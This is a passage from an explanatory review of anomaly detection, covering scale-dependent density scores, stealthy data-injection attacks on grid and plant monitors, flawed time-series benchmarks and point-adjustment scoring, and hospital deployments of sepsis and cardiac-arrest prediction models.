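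p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

The density of a reading depends on the measurement scale, falling where the scale is stretched and rising where it is compressed. Suppose a machine's vibration x has the density e⁻ˣ. A reading of 0.01 then has about 20 times the density of a reading of 3, so 3 looks like the anomaly. If the engineer records the logarithm of the vibration instead, the density becomes x·e⁻ˣ, and the reading of 3 has about 15 times the density of 0.01. The reading of 0.01 now looks like the anomaly, although both scales carry the same information about the machine.

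Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of scale can produce almost any ranking of points, or make the density uniform so that no point stands out. They recommend dividing the density by a second density that describes where anomalies are likely to fall, because this ratio does not depend on the scale. The engineer must then explicitly guess what the anomalies look like, which the original method seemed to avoid. Some researchers still attribute the failures on images to poor density estimates, but Le Lan and Dinh reply that this assumes normal and abnormal data never overlap. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, also warns that a perfect density cannot guarantee good anomaly detection.

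### Doing harm below the threshold

Someone who can alter the data may aim for these blind spots on purpose. In general terms, the attacker looks for a change a to the true readings x that solves

maximise harm(a) subject to s(x + a) ≤ τ

where s is the anomaly score and τ the alarm threshold. Researchers studied this problem in power grids before deep detectors became common. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, extended a conference paper of 2009 on the software that control centres use to work out the state of a grid from its meters.

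The software assumes that the meter readings z follow z = Hx + e, where x now stands for the unknown state of the grid, H is a matrix that describes the network and e is measurement error. It computes the best-fitting state x̂ and raises an alarm if the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds τ. Suppose that an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for any vector c. The estimated state moves to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

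‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The estimate is now wrong by c, but the residual has not changed, so lowering the threshold cannot expose the attack. The same algebra applies to the linear autoencoder, where adding (99, 99) to the healthy readings (1, 1) leaves the score at zero.

In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to control only 10 meters in most cases to falsify one chosen state variable by a chosen amount. Liu, Ning and Reiter stress that the attacker also needs to know the current layout of the grid, which changes often and which normally only the control centre knows. Many of the meters are in protected substations. The proof covers a simplified linear model that becomes less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice that something is wrong.

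Other manipulations raise the score, so the threshold limits how much harm they can do unnoticed. For example, a detector might compare each ten-minute reading with a prediction, with differences on a healthy machine following a bell curve with standard deviation 1. An attacker who knows the prediction can report a value that differs from it by just under the threshold.

| Threshold | False alarms a year | Largest difference that stays hidden |
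|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2,390 | 2 |
| 3 | about 142 | 3 |
| 4 | about 3 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 halves the error an attacker can hide, but it multiplies false alarms by about 700. Because real faults are so rare, few operators could accept that many.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, argue that detectors need a different measure for an attacker who always stays below the detection threshold. Recall against such an attacker is zero by definition. They propose measuring the harm the attacker can do and comparing detectors at the same rate of false alarms.

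By this measure, detectors that remember past deviations did better than detectors that judge each reading alone, although most earlier work had used the latter. A common version keeps a running total, known as a CUSUM:

S_new = max(0, S_old + |r| − δ)

Here r is the latest difference between reading and prediction, and δ is an allowance slightly larger than the average size of r on a healthy machine. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds its own threshold. In the example above, the healthy average is about 0.8, so δ could be 1. If the detector only checks single readings against a threshold of 3, an attacker can hold the difference just below 3 indefinitely. With the running total, the same difference adds almost 2 to S at every reading and soon causes an alarm. To stay hidden for long, the attacker has to keep the average difference close to 1. Raising the threshold on S to reduce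 false alarms gives the attacker a fixed amount of extra deviation to use, but doesn't raise the average they can sustain.

The delay-timer described earlier offers no such protection, because it ignores every reading below the threshold. But a running total could cause false alarms, because it also accumulates harmless drift, such as that caused by a long heatwave.

Urbina and colleagues illustrated the difference on a room-sized water-treatment plant, where they kept an acid pump running while its status signal showed it as off. With both tests set to a false-alarm probability of 1%, only the running total detected the manipulation. They also found that false sensor readings were easier to hide than false commands to equipment, and that the harm depended partly on how the plant's controller responded.

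### Why screening out manipulated inputs is hard

Another possible defence is a separate check that rejects manipulated inputs before a failure predictor uses them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that building such a check is closer in difficulty to making the predictor itself resist manipulation than one might expect, given that the check doesn't have to recover the right answer.

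Tramèr considers a classifier that can either label an input or reject it. It is robust at distance ε around an input if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone who has such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Give the altered input to the original system, and use its label if it provides one.
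2. If it rejects the input, search all points within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that point.

The search always succeeds, because the unaltered input is within ε/2 and the system accepts it. Any other accepted point the search could find is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the unaltered input, so its label must also be correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect n errors can correct about n/2. He also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system with rejection that is robust at ε, although that system may reject some unaltered inputs.

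The search would take far too long with a deep network, so the proof does not provide a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to test whether published claims are plausible. One method's reported accuracy was 75% against changes of up to 2.9 on a standard image dataset. This implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 methods he examined, 12 implied results far beyond the best classifiers of the time. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, not against an adaptive attacker who designs the manipulation around the defence, and later attacks broke many of them.

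The argument does not rule out that unlimited computing time makes robust classification much easier, but Tramèr doubts this because the evidence suggests that a shortage of data is the main obstacle. His theorem also requires labelled classes, so it applies more directly to a predictor trained on known faults than to a model of healthy operation. The proof requires a distance measure in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Dynamic time warping, which some researchers prefer for sensor signals, lacks this property, so the proof does not cover attacks measured that way.

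A plant or hospital cannot use any of these theorems to calculate how often its detector will miss something. That depends on how many real faults move the readings in directions the model treats as normal, and on how many attackers have the knowledge and access that the proofs assume. Estimating either number requires records of real failures and intrusions.

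## Benchmark tests and how their scoring misled

To compare detectors, researchers run them on public datasets in which someone has marked the anomalies. A detector typically trains on the first part of a recording and scores the rest, and the researchers check its alarms against the marks. They often report F1, which combines precision P and recall R and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

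By 2021, papers on deep detectors were reporting F1 scores above 0.9 on some of these datasets. Much of that success came from poor test data and a generous scoring rule.

### Four flaws in the test data

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular benchmark datasets, from Yahoo, NASA, Numenta and a research group that recorded data from servers. They described four flaws and advised researchers to abandon all of these datasets.

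Many of the anomalies are trivial, meaning that one line of basic code can find them. For example, the line might flag any reading that differs from the previous one by more than a fixed amount. Such one-line programs solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86%. Wu and Keogh used the known answers to find the best settings for each series, so the same code can't be expected to reach 86% on new data. Even so, a complex network's good score on these series doesn't show that its complexity was necessary.

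Anomalies in the benchmarks are often unrealistically dense. In three of the NASA series, a single marked anomaly covers more than half of the test data, and one server recording has 21 separate anomalies in a short stretch.

Some labels are wrong. Numenta's New York taxi demand data has five labeled anomalies, including Thanksgiving, Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a large protest march. A detector that flagged those days would lose points for false alarms.

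Finally, anomalies tend to bunch at the end of a series, probably because many recordings stop when the system fails. A rule that always flags the last reading therefore has a good chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh built a replacement, the UCR archive, in which each series has exactly one anomaly and the detector only has to locate it. They confirmed some anomalies with separate evidence. In one pulse recording, for example, a simultaneous electrocardiogram showed an abnormal heartbeat at the marked place. They made others by hand, for instance by inserting a left footstep into a record of right footsteps. Liu and Paparrizos, in *The Elephant in the Room*, object that real recordings usually contain several anomalies, and that marking only the most prominent one leaves the others mislabelled as normal. The archive also covers only single-sensor series, as *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies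 for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* points out, so it cannot test whether a detector can detect a broken relationship between sensors.

### How random scores earned a high F1

A scoring rule called point adjustment gives a detector credit for every reading in a marked event if it flags any one of them. The reasoning is that one alarm during a fault is enough to send an engineer. But false alarms are still counted one reading at a time, so a single hit in a long event can outweigh many false alarms.

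Suppose a series has 20 readings, readings 9 to 16 belong to a fault, and a detector picks readings 3 and 12 at random.

| Scoring rule | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading separately | 1 of 8 readings | 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Point adjustment | 8 of 8 readings | 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Every event once | 1 of 1 events | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

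The detector knows nothing about the machine, but two random picks hit this fault about 65% of the time. Longer events are even easier to hit. If a detector flags each reading with probability q, it hits an event of L readings with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴸ

Point adjustment counts every reading in an anomalous event as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. A detector that flags 1% of readings at random has a 10% chance of flagging at least one in an event of 10 readings, 63% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 1,000. Researchers usually report the F1 at whichever threshold gives the best result. If 5% of readings are anomalous, choosing the flagging rate this way gives a random detector an F1 of about 0.37 with events of 10 readings, 0.77 with 100 and 0.95 with 1,000.

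In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) showed that this happens on real benchmarks, where events generally last 100 to 5,000 readings. They compared seven deep detectors with random scores on recordings from two water-system testbeds (SWaT and WADI), two NASA spacecraft (MSL and SMAP) and a set of servers (SMD).

| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best deep, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Untrained network, unadjusted | Best deep, unadjusted |
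|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.789 | 0.810 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.331 | 0.570 |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.236 | 0.217 |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.333 |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.466 | 0.529 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. The exception was SMD, whose events are short, averaging about 90 readings.

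A second check uses an untrained network, whose small random weights make it output almost zero for any input. Its reconstruction error is therefore roughly the size of the input, so it flags large readings. Without point adjustment, a graph network called GDN beat it on four datasets, and each of the other six detectors beat it on at most one. On most of these datasets, training had added little to a rule that flags large values.

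Kim and colleagues proposed crediting a detector with a whole event only if it flags more than K% of the event's readings. On SWaT, averaging the results over all values of K gave 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for randomly generated anomaly scores.

Researchers have since introduced many other measures, and Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random scores could still exploit them. He used the 250 series of the UCR archive and five older datasets. Under any of these measures, a single random run reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of series. Some measures failed when he kept the best of several random runs. Under Affiliation-F1, which rewards alarms close to an event, the best of three runs reached the 90% level on at least a quarter of the series. Results for measures based on the precision-recall curve barely changed, except on the Numenta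 data. Researchers do something similar to keeping the best run when they try many settings and publish the one that scores highest on the test data.

### Deep against simple detectors

Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared deep detectors with principal component analysis (PCA), a simple method equivalent to the linear autoencoder described earlier. Without point adjustment, PCA reached an F1 of 0.833 on SWaT, compared with 0.810 for the best published deep detector. It also led by 0.501 to 0.347 on WADI and by 0.572 to 0.526 on SMD. They then trained linear models to imitate the deep ones. The imitation of GDN scored 0.808 on SWaT, almost the same as the original, so GDN's extra complexity added almost nothing to detection there.

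Like a linear autoencoder, PCA can miss extreme readings that keep their usual proportions. Its good results suggest that few of the test anomalies were of this kind, but real faults still might be.

PCA's lead on SWaT also depends on the error scaling and the metric. Sarfraz and colleagues gave each method the threshold that worked best on the test data and the best of three ways to scale its errors. When both methods used the scaling that suited GDN, GDN had an F1 of 0.810 and PCA had 0.756. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on a single threshold, was 0.762 for GDN and at most 0.744 for PCA. But on a 112-sensor version of WADI, PCA had the higher F1 with all three scalings.

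The TSB-AD benchmark, which Liu and Paparrizos published in 2024, was a larger and more careful test. It contains 870 single-sensor and 200 multi-sensor series from 40 datasets, checked by four people with the help of detection algorithms. Liu and Paparrizos tuned 40 detectors on a separate set of series, trying more than 450 variants. Their preferred score, VUS-PR, is the area under the precision-recall curve, with credit for alarms that come a few readings before an event starts or after it ends.

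PCA applied to sliding windows ranked first on single-sensor series, where simple statistical methods took eight of the top 12 places. On multi-sensor series, two of the top three methods were neural networks. Simple neural networks generally did better than elaborate ones such as advanced transformers.

### Newer tests, pretrained models and language models

A pretrained time-series model learns from a large collection of recordings and then needs little or no training on a new machine, which would be useful where failures are rare. In TSB-AD, pretrained forecasters ranked first and third at finding isolated abnormal points but did poorly on long anomalous sequences. Liu and Paparrizos attribute this to the models predicting one value at a time from a short window, which a long anomaly soon fills. They also warn that pretraining data can overlap with the test data. MOMENT, one of the pretrained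 models they tested, had anomaly-detection datasets in its training collection.

*Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) compared pretrained models with a trivial baseline, the moving variance, which measures only how much recent readings fluctuate. The moving variance had an average rank of 4.00 on precision-recall measures, better than the 5.13 of a recent deep detector and the 7.47 of an unmodified pretrained model. Adapting that pretrained model with an added training step improved its rank to 3.77, ahead of the moving variance, and another model adapted the same way reached 2.13.

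In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested an anomaly detector that uses linear regression to predict each reading as a weighted sum of the previous ones. It had the best average rank among 22 methods on six single-sensor datasets, but some of that evidence relies on point adjustment. On the Numenta data, the detector scored 0.998 with point adjustment but only 0.117 when each event counted once and the alarm had to come within its first five readings. On TSB-AD, where they used VUS-PR instead, it ranked first for isolated anomalous points but lower for anomalous sequences, and a multi-sensor version ranked first on multi-sensor series.

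*AnomSeer* (2026) trained a language model to read time series directly and explain its findings, and reports better results than classical methods on all four types of anomaly tested. That comparison covers basic methods such as fixed thresholds and frequency analysis, so it does not show that the model would beat the best detectors in TSB-AD.

Berghaus (2026), in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, had Claude Opus 4.8 write the detector. The model edited a short program about 100 times in an hour, checking each version on artificial anomalies added to training data. The resulting programs summarise the frequencies in each window and measure its Mahalanobis distance from normal windows, without a neural network. Two programs, one for single-sensor series and one for multi-sensor series, together had the highest VUS-PR on nine of 16 groups of datasets, while Time-RCD, a pretrained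 model, led on three. Only two of the nine wins were on collections that Wu and Keogh had rejected.

Berghaus also used *TAB* (2025), a benchmark with 816 single-sensor and 214 multi-sensor series. His multi-sensor program led on four of the five measures, but for single sensors, k-means, a decades-old clustering method, did best on the precision-based measures. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) notes that existing surveys all find that no single detector suits every kind of data.

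### The case for deep detectors

Defenders of deep methods can reply that most of these tests don't need what a deep network offers. A network should help most where many sensors interact or the normal pattern is strongly non-linear. Liu and Paparrizos suggest, based on their multi-sensor results, that complex cases often need more modelling capacity than statistical methods have. Yugay and colleagues found that KAN-AD, a small neural network, beat linear regression on anomalies in the shape of a pattern, scoring 0.77 against 0.48 when each event counted once. It also led on anomalies in a trend. In both kinds of anomaly, the evidence is spread over many readings, so no single prediction error has to be large.

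Another reply is that the usual training method is at fault. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) cites work showing that deep detectors miss subtle, prolonged anomalies because they never learn a clear boundary around normal data. Training on artificial anomalies can teach a detector this boundary, but it may not recognise faults that differ from the artificial ones.

Unfair tuning could also explain some of the deep detectors' poor results. Yugay and colleagues ran them with settings recommended in the original papers, which may not have suited every dataset. In TSB-AD, however, all methods went through the same tuning process, and simple ones still led on single-sensor series.

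The multi-sensor argument is plausible but unsettled. Linear regression later ranked first on TSB-AD's multi-sensor series, and the program Claude wrote led on three of five multi-sensor groups. Deep detectors did best on SWaT and SMD, however. Anyone proposing a deep detector for a plant with hundreds of sensors should therefore test it against PCA and linear regression on that plant's own data.

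### What a benchmark cannot show about a ward or a plant

Anomalies make up about 12% of SWaT's test data, so a detector's precision on it is far higher than it would be in real use, where faults are rarer. A detector with 80% recall and 80% precision on SWaT would have a precision of only about 3% if one reading in 1,000 were faulty.

Benchmarks also give detectors information they would lack in real use. In many papers, researchers choose the threshold after seeing the test results, while a hospital has to choose one beforehand. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) follows the common practice of scaling each series by its overall average and spread, which requires future readings that a bedside monitor would not yet have.

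The choice of test cases can favour anomalies that existing methods already find. When Liu and Paparrizos turned multi-sensor recordings into single-sensor series, they kept only the series on which at least one detector scored well. This helped remove bad labels, but it may also have removed real faults that every detector missed. SWaT's anomalies are staged attacks on a small testbed, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a detector will find worn bearings or blocked filters.

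*Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues from industrial experience that what counts as an anomaly also depends on who needs the alarm. A heart rate of 150 is normal during an exercise test and alarming in a patient who is asleep, but a dataset has to give each reading one label. F1 and VUS-PR also don't account for whether an alarm leaves enough time to act. Some specialised measures, such as the CARE score for wind turbines, reward early detection, but they don't show whether anyone would have responded.

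## Patient monitoring in records and in hospital trials

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen level crosses a fixed limit. Most of these alarms are false or need no action, and nurses who hear them all day begin to respond slowly or not at all, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. A deep model could reduce alarm fatigue by raising fewer false alarms, but it could also make it worse by adding more alarms.

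Hospital patient monitors sound a large number of alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored all the monitor data from 461 adults in intensive care and had nurse scientists check 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms. Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, give a figure for intensive care of about 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or one every eight minutes, with 89% of rhythm alarms false. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a higher average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, with 771 in one unit. It also cites a week-long count in which only 119 of 2,176 alarms led to a change in treatment.

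According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their time responding to alarms. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses ignore alarms or switch them off when they shouldn't, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

### Abnormal heartbeats in stored recordings

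An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. *Unsupervised feature learning for electrocardiogram data using the convolutional variational autoencoder* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a variational autoencoder trained on 596,000 ECG recordings, each 8.2 seconds long, from 1,278 intensive-care patients in South Korea. The autoencoder's reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score. It is not strictly a normal behaviour model, because its training data still included abnormal rhythms.

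They tested the model on two other collections. Its AUC was 0.85 on recordings from 10,646 patients in Shaoxing, China. It caught 58% of the abnormal recordings at the threshold that gave the best F1 on this collection. More than half of those it missed showed atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, and the missed cases had fewer irregular beats than the ones it caught.

On the second collection, from Boston, the AUC was 0.84 and the recall at the same threshold was 0.53. The paper's discussion gives the recall as 0.73, apparently by mistake. The results table lists 0.73 as the accuracy, the share of all recordings judged correctly, and its other figures are consistent only with a recall of 0.53.

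In *Sparse Temporal AutoEncoder for ECG Anomaly Detection*, Daci, Taleb-Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a newer detector only on normal recordings, using 8,167 from a public collection. Their autoencoder reconstructs each ECG from both the raw signal and a breakdown of its frequencies. Adding the frequencies raised its AUC from 0.781 to 0.872. Three earlier detectors, published between 2023 and 2025, had each reached 0.860 on the same collection, so recent progress on this test has been slow.

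In both studies, the test data had a far higher proportion of abnormal recordings than a monitor would usually receive. The last column of the table gives the precision expected if 1% of recordings were abnormal, calculated with Bayes' rule.

| Test | Abnormal share | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1% abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, Shaoxing | 28% | 0.58 | 8% | 0.75 | about 0.07 |
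| Jang and colleagues, Boston | 50% | 0.53 | 8% | 0.88 | about 0.06 |
| Daci and colleagues | 58% | 0.80 | 20% | 0.85 | about 0.04 |

A monitor that split a patient's ECG into 8.2-second segments would score more than 10,000 of them a day. At a false-alarm rate of 8%, it would wrongly flag about 840, several times the alarm load that Gim and colleagues describe. Requiring several abnormal segments in a row would remove many of these false alarms, but not those from a patient whose healthy ECG the model always scores as abnormal. Daci and colleagues also chose their threshold using the labels of the test recordings. They present the detector as a screening tool that passes suspicious recordings to an expert.

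### Why normal differs between patients

Healthy people can have quite different heart rates and ECG shapes, and a seriously ill patient's readings may be stable but abnormal for the population. Designers therefore have to decide whether a detector should learn what is normal for the population or for the individual patient.

Jang and colleagues counted unusually slow or fast heartbeats as normal if the rhythm started in the usual place in the heart. They reasoned that the shape of the signal is normal and that a simple count can detect the rate. This is sensible for a rhythm detector, but a resting patient whose heart has just sped up may be in trouble. They also found that ECGs from intensive care and from routine check-ups formed separate groups in the model's code. A detector trained on people attending check-ups might therefore flag many intensive-care patients all day, while one trained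 in intensive care could treat signs of serious illness as normal.

A high anomaly score can have causes other than illness. When Jang and colleagues ran their model over whole hospital stays, the highest scores came from electrical noise and patient movement, while abnormal rhythms mostly scored lower.

Fan, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Global-key region collaborative noise-aware for electrocardiogram signal quality assessment*, built a detector for noise in heart recordings. They define a normal recording as one clean enough to read, even if it shows a diseased heart. They add artificial noise to clean recordings and train an autoencoder to recover the originals. A second network estimates from the remaining errors whether noise caused them, since illness and harmless variation can also leave errors. On four public datasets, the detector's F1 ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. A detector like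 this could screen out unreadable signals before another model is used to detect illness, but its score does not indicate whether the patient is well.

Another approach is to learn what is normal for each person. In *Soft Transducer for Patient’s Vitals Telemonitoring with Deep Learning-Based Personalized Anomaly Detection*, Arpaia, Crauso and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder on public data from 50 people aged 26 to 35. They then retrained it separately for each of five volunteers, who measured their vital signs twice a day for 30 days. The volunteers created abnormal readings by stressing their bodies, for example with a short run.

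The personal models detected all the labelled anomalies, but each volunteer supplied only 12 test readings, and the anomalies came from running rather than illness. The general model's reported AUC of 0.81 is also very uncertain, because one of the two classes in that test contained only three readings. The model classified two of the three correctly, which gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 9% to 99% for its accuracy on that class.

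The choice of inputs limits this system too. It estimates blood pressure from heart rate and oxygen level rather than measuring it continuously, and the formula it uses was fitted with the help of a blood-pressure cuff. If a patient's pressure fell while the other two readings stayed the same, the estimate would not change and the autoencoder would miss the drop.

Personal models also need training data from a period of good health. A volunteer at home can provide this, but a patient who arrives in intensive care is already ill, so a model trained on the first hours of data may classify the illness as normal.

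### Brain recordings with doctors' labels

Some seizures cause no visible movement, so staff can miss them in an unconscious patient. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, can reveal them, but few hospitals have enough specialists to read it around the clock. In *Deep-Learning-Based Automated Anomaly Detection of EEGs in Intensive Care Units*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find spikes and sharp waves, brief patterns associated with epilepsy, in recordings from eight patients at a hospital in Taiwan. Despite the term "anomaly detection" in the title, the network is a supervised predictor, trained on examples that doctors had marked.

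The network detected 93.1% of the abnormal windows and correctly classified 96.2% of the normal ones. However, Wu and colleagues split the windows between training and testing without keeping each patient's data together. The network could therefore have learned patterns specific to these eight patients' brains, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work on other patients.

Each window lasts only 160 milliseconds, so if 3.8% of normal windows are flagged, a normal recording produces about 14 false flags a minute. A usable alarm would have to combine many windows, and the study did not test a rule for doing so. The network could also predict abnormal windows in advance, but recall fell to 82% at nine windows (about 1.5 seconds), the longest interval tested.

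### A sepsis model that declines to judge

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, a deep model for predicting sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. COMPOSER is a supervised predictor, trained on patients with and without sepsis, but it includes a check that works much like an anomaly detector.

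The model's encoder compresses each new set of vital signs, laboratory results and measurement times into a shorter code. The model then compares this code with stored codes from earlier patients, some with sepsis and some without. If the new code is too unlike both groups, the model labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. Otherwise, another network calculates the risk of sepsis. This check for similarity uses a method called conformal prediction, and the developers can set how strict it is.

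Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients from two US medical centres. The program gave no prediction for about 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. Across the test groups, a median of 1.1% of septic patients received no prediction in any window leading up to their sepsis.

At the hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a unit with 20 beds, that is about 21 false alarms a day instead of 142. Some of the reduction may come from COMPOSER's different handling of missing data rather than from withholding predictions. Precision rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If both models caught the same share of sepsis cases, such a large drop in false alarms should have raised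 precision much more, so the two measures may be based on different ways of counting alarms.

About half of the false alarms still flagged patients who had another serious problem within 72 hours, such as needing a ventilator, or who developed sepsis later than the model had predicted.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that when the program labels a case indeterminate, it isn't obvious how a nurse should treat it differently from a low-risk one. They suggest that the program could recommend further tests when too much data is missing. The check is meant to catch accidental problems, such as recording errors and unfamiliar patients, rather than data that someone has manipulated to look familiar.

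### Before and after COMPOSER in San Diego

COMPOSER later went into use at two emergency departments in San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average, and in over half of cases the nurse notified a doctor immediately.

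In-hospital deaths among septic patients fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The study's headline figure is a reduction of 1.9 points, measured against a statistical estimate that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). That estimate was based on earlier trends and the patients' characteristics. The 1.9-point reduction corresponds to 22 lives saved and the 0.8-point drop to about nine, so more than half of the claimed benefit depends on the estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen.

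A before-and-after study can show that staff used a system and that results changed around the time it arrived. It is much weaker evidence that the system caused the change, because other things, such as the season, the staff or the mix of patients, may also have changed. The statistical model adjusts for some of these, but only if somebody measured them. Both departments started using COMPOSER, so Boussina and colleagues had no similar department without it to compare over the same months. They report no other quality-improvement projects at the time, but note that a new alert can briefly raise awareness of sepsis regardless of its accuracy.

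An alert can also change who counts as a patient with sepsis. If it leads doctors to look harder for infection, they may diagnose more mild cases, and the death rate among septic patients will fall even if no one's treatment improves. The number of septic patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but the departments may simply have been busier, and the severity of illness at the time of sepsis was similar in the two periods.

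Better treatment plausibly explains at least some of the improvement. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of early sepsis treatments and tests rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. Patients also received antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor, although nurses probably chose to do so for the patients who looked most obviously infected. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

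### DeepCARS on Korean hospital wards

DeepCARS, made by the South Korean company VUNO, predicts cardiac arrest on general wards, where patients are not under constant observation. It is a supervised model that uses age, four routine vital signs and the times staff recorded them to give each patient a risk score from 0 to 100.

*Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month test of the system, DeepCARS, at four hospitals, alongside older scores that add up points for abnormal vital signs. The study covered 55,083 patients, with 50 cardiac arrests and 355 unplanned transfers to intensive care. For predicting either event within 24 hours, DeepCARS had an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.767 for the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and 0.756 for a similar score. At the same recall, DeepCARS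 raised about a third as many alarms as NEWS.

The hospital's rapid response team acted on about 22% of DeepCARS alarms, compared with 10% of NEWS alarms. This is an improvement, but the team still took no action on nearly four out of five DeepCARS alarms.

In this prospective study, the system scored patients as their data arrived, which is a harder test than replaying old records. The study measured accuracy but not whether patients did better. The response team could see the alarms, so the result also depends partly on how staff responded. A transfer to intensive care counted as a correct prediction even if the alarm had prompted it, and if treatment on the ward prevented a transfer, the alarm counted as a false positive in the AUC.

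In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied patient outcomes at one of these hospitals during 2023. Of 35,627 admissions, 2,906 triggered an alert. When staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours, 1.06% went on to have a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% when they did not. After adjustment for differences such as age, the risk was 46% lower when staff responded.

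These groups are a poor substitute for randomized ones because staff decided which patients received a response. The response team worked only on weekdays from 7:00 to 18:00, so many patients without a response arrived when fewer staff were available. Patients without a response were also older and had worse vital signs on admission. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone had responded would probably be counted in the group without a response, which would make responding look more effective than it was. The comparison is based on 15 arrests in one group and 31 in the other, and several authors worked for VUNO.

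Even a perfect comparison of these groups would measure only the benefit of responding to a DeepCARS alert. To measure the benefit of having the system, researchers would have to compare wards with and without it.

In the same data, 24 of the 70 arrests, about a third, occurred among the 32,721 admissions that never reached the alert threshold. The other 46 occurred in patients with an alert. Responses to alerts may have prevented some arrests, and counting those would raise recall, but the 24 patients would still have had no warning from DeepCARS.

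### Why accuracy on stored records often falls in use

Boussina and colleagues report that University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Score, a widely used commercial predictor, and found substantially lower recall and precision than the company had reported, with an unacceptable number of false alarms. A review, *Sepsis biomarkers and diagnostic tools with a focus on machine learning*, cites AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99 for sepsis models in intensive care. This wide range suggests that a good result in one set of records is a poor predictor of performance at another hospital.

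One reason is that medical records reflect the habits of the staff as well as the condition of the patient. Gim and colleagues point out that clinicians measure something when they have a reason to, so the timing of a test is informative. A model may correctly learn that an urgent blood test signals trouble, but this adds little if the doctor who ordered the test already suspects the illness. The signal may also be unreliable at a hospital that orders the same test routinely. Shashikumar and colleagues likewise name differences in working practices and missing data among the main causes of lost accuracy at new sites.

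A model's performance also depends on the mix of patients. Gim and colleagues cite cardiac-arrest models that worked well on one hospital's wards but had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.65 for its intensive-care patients. A model can separate sick from healthy patients on a ward using signs that nearly everyone in intensive care shows, so those signs are less useful there.

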